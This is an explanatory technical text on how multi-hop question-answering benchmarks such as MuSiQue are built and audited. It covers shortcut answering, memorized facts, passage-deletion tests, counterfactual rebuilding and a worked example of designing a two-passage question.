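Remembering the whole answer is probably not the main reason models still answer MuSiQue questions correctly when a passage is missing. GPT-5 matched the stored answer on 25.0% of the questions with no text, whereas about three quarters of the correct answers in Tao and colleagues' audit stayed correct when a passage was removed. The models and marking differ, but the gap is wide. In many cases, the model more likely remembers one link and reads the rest, as in the Thom Yorke example.

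Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Sufficient Context*. They had a language model judge whether each text contained enough information for a definite answer, which it did with 93% accuracy on 115 difficult examples. Leading models of the time answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the text was insufficient. Models still answered some of these questions correctly after the researchers excluded those the models could answer without any text. Incomplete text can therefore help a model reach an answer that it could not get from the text or its memory alone.

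In HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, Tao and colleagues removed only the marked supporting sentences from one article, so there is a particular risk that the rest of that article, or a distractor, repeats the missing fact. In MuSiQue they removed the whole passage, which may be one reason its BNR is higher. Guessing matters most for yes/no questions and for choices between two names.

An answer that stays the same when the text is changed may be wrong, so BNR starts from questions the model got right. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) tested small open models on MuSiQue's official unanswerable versions of its texts. Models that had answered correctly with the full text gave the same correct answer again for 18.3% to 22.4% of questions. But when a model's answer stayed the same across the full text, the unanswerable text and a control text of the same length, that answer was correct only 15% to 29%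 of the time.

Lei and Liu also found that a supporting sentence can affect a model even when deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. In HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, they deleted a supporting sentence and, separately, an equally long sentence from the same passage that was not marked as support. For pairs of deletions where neither changed the answer, they compared the scores the model gave to every possible next word before and after each deletion. Deleting the supporting sentence changed the pattern of scores more in 82.7% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

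BNR therefore measures whether a model needed a passage, not whether it used one, a limit that Tao and colleagues acknowledge. Need is the relevant property for judging a benchmark. A model that connected two passages and a model that could have skipped one give the same answer, and only a question that cannot be answered without both passages distinguishes them.

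## Making both passages necessary

HotpotQA's workers started from two passages and tried to write a question that needed both, with no way of testing whether a reader could skip a step. For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues instead started with simple questions that people had already written, joined them in pairs, and discarded the pairs in which a model could answer the second question without the first.

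### Joining two single-step questions

The simple questions came from five existing collections based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD, each with its own paragraph and answer. Two questions can form a pair if their paragraphs differ, the answer to the first is a name that occurs in the second, and the answer to the second does not occur in the first. The answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so that question pairs with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Replacing the name with a description gives "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Software checked that both mentions of a name referred to the same thing. The crowd workers who later wrote the combined questions rejected only 8% of the pairs for mismatched references.

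A pair of questions can meet all these requirements even if a reader can answer the second without answering the first. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. As in the bonobo question, the supplied text contains only one candidate answer, so a reader can find it without identifying the author as Kurt Vonnegut.

Trivedi and colleagues therefore set two formal conditions. Let q₁ and q₂ be the single-step questions, a₁ and a₂ their answers, C the supplied paragraphs and M a strong trained model. Then

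M(q₂ with a₁ masked, C) ≠ a₂,

M(q₁, no text) ≠ a₁ and M(q₂, no text) ≠ a₂.

The first condition requires the model to fail when the linking name is left blank. For example, given "Who succeeded ___?" and all the paragraphs, it must not answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba". The second condition requires the model to fail each single-step question when it has no paragraphs.

To apply the first condition, they trained Longformer, a neural network for long texts, on some of the masked questions and tested it on others, with the right paragraph hidden among nine distractors. Only 26.5% of the second-step questions passed, so when two questions were joined through a shared name, the first step was unnecessary about three times out of four. Of the first-step questions, 74.5% passed the no-text test.

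The finished benchmark does not always require both passages. For simplicity, the team ran the no-text test only on first-step questions, so a model that has memorized who succeeded Nujoma does not need the second paragraph. Some disconnected pairs also got through. When the team repeated the filter on the validation questions, using models trained on the finished benchmark, only 79.0% of the second-step questions passed. Both conditions also depend on the choice of M, so a question that Longformer failed may be easy for a model that has memorized far more of Wikipedia.

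### When skipping a step pays

If a model gets each of k steps right with probability p, it can score at most pᵏ by the intended route. The filter is meant to push r, the model's chance of getting the last step right without the earlier ones, below pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and k = 2, pᵏ is 0.81. Trivedi and colleagues assume that r is never above p, so skipping the earlier steps gives a higher score when r is between 0.81 and 0.9.

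Questions easily fall into that range, though it looks narrow. If the second passage contains only one possible answer, the reader doesn't need the missing name, and r is 0.9. A model that ignores the first passage then scores 90%, compared with 81% for one that reasons through both steps. With two equally plausible answers, r drops to 0.45, and the model that reasons through both steps scores 36 points higher than the other.

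A benchmark needs r to be far below 0.81. At r = 0.75, a model that reasons across both passages scores only six points higher than one that never reads the first, so a score in the seventies could come from either kind of model.

MuSiQue's results show both patterns. One tested system split each question into steps and answered them in order. It scored 57.9% F1 on two-hop questions, 47.9% on three-hop questions and 28.1% on four-hop questions. If the first score is p², then p is about 0.76, and the formula predicts 44% and 34% for the longer questions, roughly matching the actual scores. Another system read everything at once and scored about 42% regardless of the number of hops. A model that skips to the last step would show the same pattern, because r does not depend on k, but other explanations are possible.

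### Distractors and unanswerable twins

Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs. A program chooses the distractors by searching with the single-step questions after deleting the linking names, so it tends to find paragraphs that match everything except the name. It searches only paragraphs that belong to other single-step questions, because a paragraph that someone wrote a question about differs from an average Wikipedia paragraph. A model that never saw the question could pick out the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4% when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, but it scored zero with MuSiQue's distractors.

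The source of the distractors also mattered more than their number. A model that answers from one paragraph scored 41.7% when given 20 paragraphs with distractors drawn from all of Wikipedia, and 32.0% when the distractors came from the chosen pool. Cutting the pool version to ten paragraphs lowered its score to 28.0%, so adding paragraphs did not block this shortcut.

The crowd workers' final set has 24,814 questions, of which 16,899 have two hops. Trivedi and colleagues compared this set with two earlier benchmarks, training every model on about 20,000 questions from each. The table gives F1 scores for the answers.

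| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8% | 60.1% | 32.0% |
| Model without the question | 18.4% | 50.1% | 3.4% |
| Model without the paragraphs | 19.6% | 27.0% | 4.6% |
| Test for disconnected reasoning | 68.8% | 63.4% | 37.8% |
| People | 84.5% | 83.2% | 78.0% |

The single-paragraph model lost about 30 points, while people lost only five or six. Most of the model's loss came from the filter. The same model scored 59.2% on a version of MuSiQue built without the filter, though the comparison is not exact because a program had to write that version's combined questions. The split between training and test data mattered even more. One simple question can be part of many combined ones, so the team kept the two sets from sharing any single-step question, answer or paragraph. With a random split, the single-paragraph model scored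 85.1%.

The best model scored 49.8% on MuSiQue, 28 points below people, whereas the gap on 2WikiMultihopQA was about three points. MuSiQue's wide gap did not last, and the models in the 2026 audit answered most of its questions correctly even with a passage missing.

A second version of MuSiQue pairs every question with an unanswerable twin. To make the twin, a program picks one of the question's single steps and ensures that its answer appears in none of the 20 paragraphs. The scoring follows the same team's earlier test on HotpotQA, so a model earns credit only if it also correctly labels the paragraphs for both twins as sufficient or insufficient. The single-paragraph model's test score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, and the best model's from 52.3% to 34.8%. One researcher judged 50 of these texts by hand and agreed with the stored label on 45.

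### Replacing facts that models remember

MuSiQue's design does not prevent a 2026 model from already knowing the facts a question depends on, such as who succeeded Sam Nujoma. One remedy is to change the facts. For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model replace the names, noun phrases and some other words in 300 Wikipedia passages. They then translated each passage into Chinese and back to change its sentences too. Human experts checked the grammar and searched the internet to make sure the new facts did not already exist. A model then wrote a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question for each passage.

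GPT-4 scored 82.3% F1 on HotpotQA and 62.8% on CofCA's two-hop questions. The two sets have different questions, so the 20-point gap may not all be due to memory. A second experiment, in which the team put 300 HotpotQA passages through the same process, gives a better estimate of memory's contribution. GPT-4 scored 78.6% on the originals, 70.5% after the team replaced names and phrases, and 67.3% after the translation. Most of the 11-point loss came from replacing names and phrases.

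Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 each step of the two-hop CofCA questions separately. It got both steps and the final answer right on 36.3% of questions, and got the final answer right after missing at least one step on another 8%. For GPT-3.5, these figures were 13.3% and 17.7%. Testing the steps separately therefore reveals some answers that a model reached by another route, but each CofCA question is based on a single rewritten passage, so the results don't show whether a reader needs two.

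*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) kept MuSiQue's questions but changed the evidence. A language model turned each question's steps into a chain of facts and replaced every intermediate and final answer with an invented one. For the Namibia question, this would mean an invented first president and an invented successor. The model then rewrote the supporting paragraphs to match. For a question with N hops, it also wrote N false chains, each departing from the true chain at a different hop. These used names of the same type, and the model wrote a short paragraph for each new false fact.

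The table gives exact match for two models as Yun and colleagues added each change.

| Text supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original supporting paragraphs | 34.96% | 59.08% |
| Rewritten paragraphs | 24.77% | 50.86% |
| Rewritten paragraphs and false chains | 19.30% | 47.74% |
| None | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The zeros show that models cannot recall the answers. The effect of the false chains is less certain. They lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by 3.1 points, but the same paper's main results list a different score for it on the full benchmark, 44.27%, and the discrepancy is larger than the effect.

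Part of the drop in scores on the rewritten paragraphs may also be unrelated to reasoning. The questions still ask about real places and people, so the text can contradict what a model learned in training, such as who was the first president of Namibia, and the model may answer from its training instead. The ablation removes either all of the text or none of it, so it does not show how many questions need each passage.

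### Complete paths to wrong answers

Tao and colleagues avoided the conflict with memory by changing the names in the question as well. In their worked example, Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript River Notes becomes Winter Letters, and the North Museum becomes Harbor Museum. The reader has to find the museum that displays the manuscript by Evan Hale's son, and no model has memorized facts about Evan Hale.

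They also planned to split one fact into two premises in at least half of each question's steps, always including the last. For example, to convey that the manuscript Winter Letters is at Harbor Museum, the text can list it as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue and elsewhere give Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. A reader then needs both sentences to link the manuscript to the museum.

At this point a reader could still answer by looking for the only museum that displays a manuscript. Adding a complete competing path prevents this. Evan's nephew, like Evan's son, wrote a manuscript that is now in a museum. The nephew's manuscript is called Cedar Pages, and the West Museum displays it. The answer now depends on the word "son", and a reader who misses it will wrongly answer "the West Museum".

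They built these paths in two ways. A strict path departs from the true path only at one chosen step. To protect the authorship step, for example, the text could make Evan's son the translator of another manuscript and say where that manuscript is on display. A flexible path may depart at a later step, and the later checks may leave only fragments of it.

Language models added the facts to existing MuSiQue passages as complete sentences and left the original text in order. True facts went into the passages that had held the original evidence, and most false ones went elsewhere. Software then checked that every planned fact was in the text, and a model checked for ambiguous references and accidental correct answers. The team fixed the final set of questions before running any deletion test, so they did not select questions for high BNR.

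The method has a loophole because a reader can sometimes answer by elimination. If someone deletes the sentence saying that Evan's son wrote Winter Letters, the text still attributes Cedar Pages to the nephew, so a careful reader can rule out Cedar Pages and choose Harbor Museum. The results suggest that current models rarely do this.

Across the 790 questions rebuilt from MuSiQue, average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. The three models' accuracy with the full text fell from a range of 86.1% to 88.7% to a range of 68.5% to 83.5%. BNR rose just as much, by 67 to 70 points, among questions that a model answered correctly in both versions. Models kept about 90% of their correct answers when ordinary background text was deleted, but about 6% when a supporting passage was deleted. With the full text, 64% to 70% of wrong answers exactly matched the endpoint of a planted path.

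A BNR near 50% is ambiguous, but one of 94.4% is much less so. No question has more than four pieces of evidence, so a question with even one dispensable piece contributes at most 3/4 to the average. If f is the share of correctly answered questions in which every piece mattered, then

0.944 ≤ f + 0.75 · (1 − f),

which makes f at least 78%.

To see which change was responsible for the effect, Tao and colleagues built partial versions of 73 questions. They ran these on the same three models and measured accuracy on six earlier models, including GPT-4o.

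| Version | BNR, current models | Accuracy, current models | Accuracy, earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 23.3% | 94.9% | 65.5% |
| New names and split premises only | 57.9% | 93.0% | 58.8% |
| With flexible paths added | 85.2% | 89.8% | 34.2% |
| With strict paths added | 86.8% | 87.9% | 25.3% |
| With both kinds of path | 91.3% | 82.8% | 19.5% |

Using new names and splitting the premises together more than doubled BNR and lowered current models' accuracy by only two points. The ablation does not separate the two changes, so the new names may account for the entire increase. Adding either kind of competing path raised BNR by nearly 30 more points. The same paths eliminated most of the earlier models' accuracy, so how much harder a benchmark becomes depends heavily on which models are tested.

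The team dropped seven of the original 80 questions because of faults inherited from MuSiQue. One of the seven was "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" The expected answer was the name of a brother, but Mahmoud Mirza is also a correct answer, and all nine models gave it.

The method also worked on other material. On 81 questions from FRAMES, a set of questions with links to Wikipedia articles, the three models were right at least 97% of the time, but BNR was only 7% to 8%. Rebuilding the questions raised it to about 89%. For a long-document version, the team hid invented chains in texts of up to 575,000 tokens. BNR was above 96%, but each figure is based on fewer than 90 of the 216 questions because the audited models answered so few correctly. Sixteen models scored from 26.1% (Kimi K2.6) to 82.6% (Claude Opus 5), a much wider spread than on the source questions.

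People checked a sample of the rebuilt MuSiQue questions and accepted 98 out of 100. They saw the marked evidence, though, so the check does not measure how well people would answer the questions without it. Tao and colleagues list other limits. Most BNR figures come from one run with the full text and one per deletion. The MuSiQue test removes a whole passage at a time, so it does not show that a reader needs both halves of a split premise. Questions built from invented people and planned chains also cover only some of the questions that people really ask.

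### Traces of editing

All of these methods change text, which can leave a trace. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks in which a model must judge whether a set of passages contains all the evidence for an answer. Builders of these benchmarks need some texts with a broken chain of evidence, and they commonly break the chain in one of two ways.

Deleting a supporting passage makes the remaining text less relevant to the question, so the deletion is easy to detect. A simple classifier that used only features such as word overlap and length ranked the intact text above the text with a missing passage 92.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The alternative is to change the bridge entity's name in the second passage only, so that the first passage leads to a person the second no longer describes. The same classifier ranked the intact text above these altered versions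 only 56.8% of the time.

But changing a name leaves a different kind of clue, because an unexpected name tends to make a passage look improbable to a language model. Han and colleagues used a language model to measure how probable the words of each passage were, one passage at a time. This method never compared the two passages, so it could not follow a chain of inference between them, yet it ranked the intact text above the version with the changed name in 99.7% of 2,214 pairs made from HotpotQA. A system can therefore score almost perfectly on this kind of test without reasoning across passages.

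One remedy is to add an extra version of each text in which the new name replaces the old one in both passages. This version is as artificial as the broken text, but its chain is intact. On a HotpotQA set of 2,276 pairs, an untrained judge, Qwen3.8-27B, ranked the original above the broken text 97% of the time. It also ranked the original above the consistently edited text 80% of the time, although both contain the full chain, and the consistently edited text above the broken one 82% of the time. The edit itself therefore affected the judge's rankings about as much as the missing link did.

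A stricter control combines two replacement names so that every edited passage appears equally often in intact and broken texts. Rating the passages separately therefore gives a scorer no advantage. All 11 systems still preferred the intact texts. But a program that only checked whether the two names were identical got a perfect score, so even this control doesn't show that a system understood the passages.

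Outsiders cannot check the HotpotQA results because Han and colleagues have not released the records. The problem they describe is still plausible, and it matters most when the correct answer is a label such as "sufficient" or "insufficient" that depends on whether someone edited the text. MuSiQue's unanswerable twins are vulnerable to it, although a model must also give the right answer to earn credit there.

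A span question is safer because detecting artificial text does not reveal which name in it is the answer. But a model can still find a shortcut if the true and false evidence look different. CRiT-QA's true evidence is rewritten Wikipedia paragraphs, while its false evidence is short paragraphs that a model wrote from scratch, so a model being tested could learn to reject the short ones. In the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, the same process inserts both the true and the false facts, so detecting an insertion does not rule out any candidate answers.

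### Building one pair, step by step

The following procedure applies these checks to an invented pair of passages. The first, from a town guide, is "Ilsa Varden made the library windows." The second, from a newspaper, is "Varden moved to Aldry after the Pelmouth workshops closed." The draft question is "To which town did the maker of the library windows move?"

1. **Write out the two steps.** Who made the library windows? Varden. To which town did Varden move? Aldry. The guide must not mention Aldry, and the newspaper must not mention the windows.

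2. **Test for memory.** Search for the invented names to make sure that they have no real counterparts in the same roles. Then put the question to several current models without any text. If one of them answers "Aldry", change the name.

3. **Blank out the bridge entity.** Ask "To which town did ___ move?" with both passages present. The draft fails, because the newspaper mentions only one move. For a model with p = 0.9, skipping the guide succeeds 90% of the time and using it 81%. So add three more people: "Varden moved to Aldry, Tace to Quenby, Bell to Harsk and Sorrel to Tolve." Picking one of the four at random now succeeds about 0.9/4 of the time, or 23%.

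4. **Complete the false paths.** Varden is still the only person in both passages, so a reader could match the names and ignore the windows. The guide needs the other three as well: "Ilsa Varden made the library windows and Oren Tace carved the library doors. Runa Bell made the station windows and Piet Sorrel carved the station benches." Now two people worked on the library and two made windows, and only Varden did both.

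5. **Run the sentence-retrieval test.** Counting "maker" and "made" as the same word, the question shares three content words with the guide's first sentence, for a Jaccard similarity of 3/11, or 0.27. It shares only "move" with the newspaper sentence, for 1/13, or 0.08. Word matching leads to a sentence that contains no destination.

6. **Remove each passage in turn.** Without the newspaper, a reader has no destinations to choose from. Without the guide, there are four, and a guess is right a quarter of the time. A model that always guesses would therefore give this question an expected BNR of (0.75 + 1)/2, or 87.5%. Remove the whole guide passage, because deleting only the words about Varden would let a reader find her by elimination. As a control, add some unrelated text to the pair and check that deleting it changes nothing.

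7. **Make a twin by swapping names.** In the twin, Tace made the library windows and Varden carved the doors, so the answer becomes Quenby. The two versions contain exactly the same words, and neither looks more edited than the other. Give credit only if a model gets both right. A model that ignores the guide will give the same answer twice and earn nothing.

8. **Fix the answer span.** "Aldry" is a single word, so there is no boundary to dispute, and exact match is enough for a model that answers with the name alone. Have people answer the question with both passages and have others try it with only one.

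9. **Test the finished set.** Keep passages and names in the training questions out of the test questions. Train a model that reads one passage at a time on the finished data, since a model that has never seen the new distractors may fail only because they are unfamiliar. Repeat steps 2 and 6 when stronger models appear.

The result needs only referential inference, because once a reader knows that Varden made the windows, the newspaper states the rest. One more change would make the question require a conclusion that neither passage states. Suppose the newspaper gives dates instead: "Sorrel left in March, Varden in April, Bell in May and Tace in June." The question could then be "Which of the people who worked on the library left first?" The answer is still a span, Varden, but a reader has to take two names from the guide and compare their dates in the newspaper. Someone with only the newspaper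 would probably choose Sorrel. Someone with only the guide could guess correctly half the time, so the guide would need to name more people who worked on the library.
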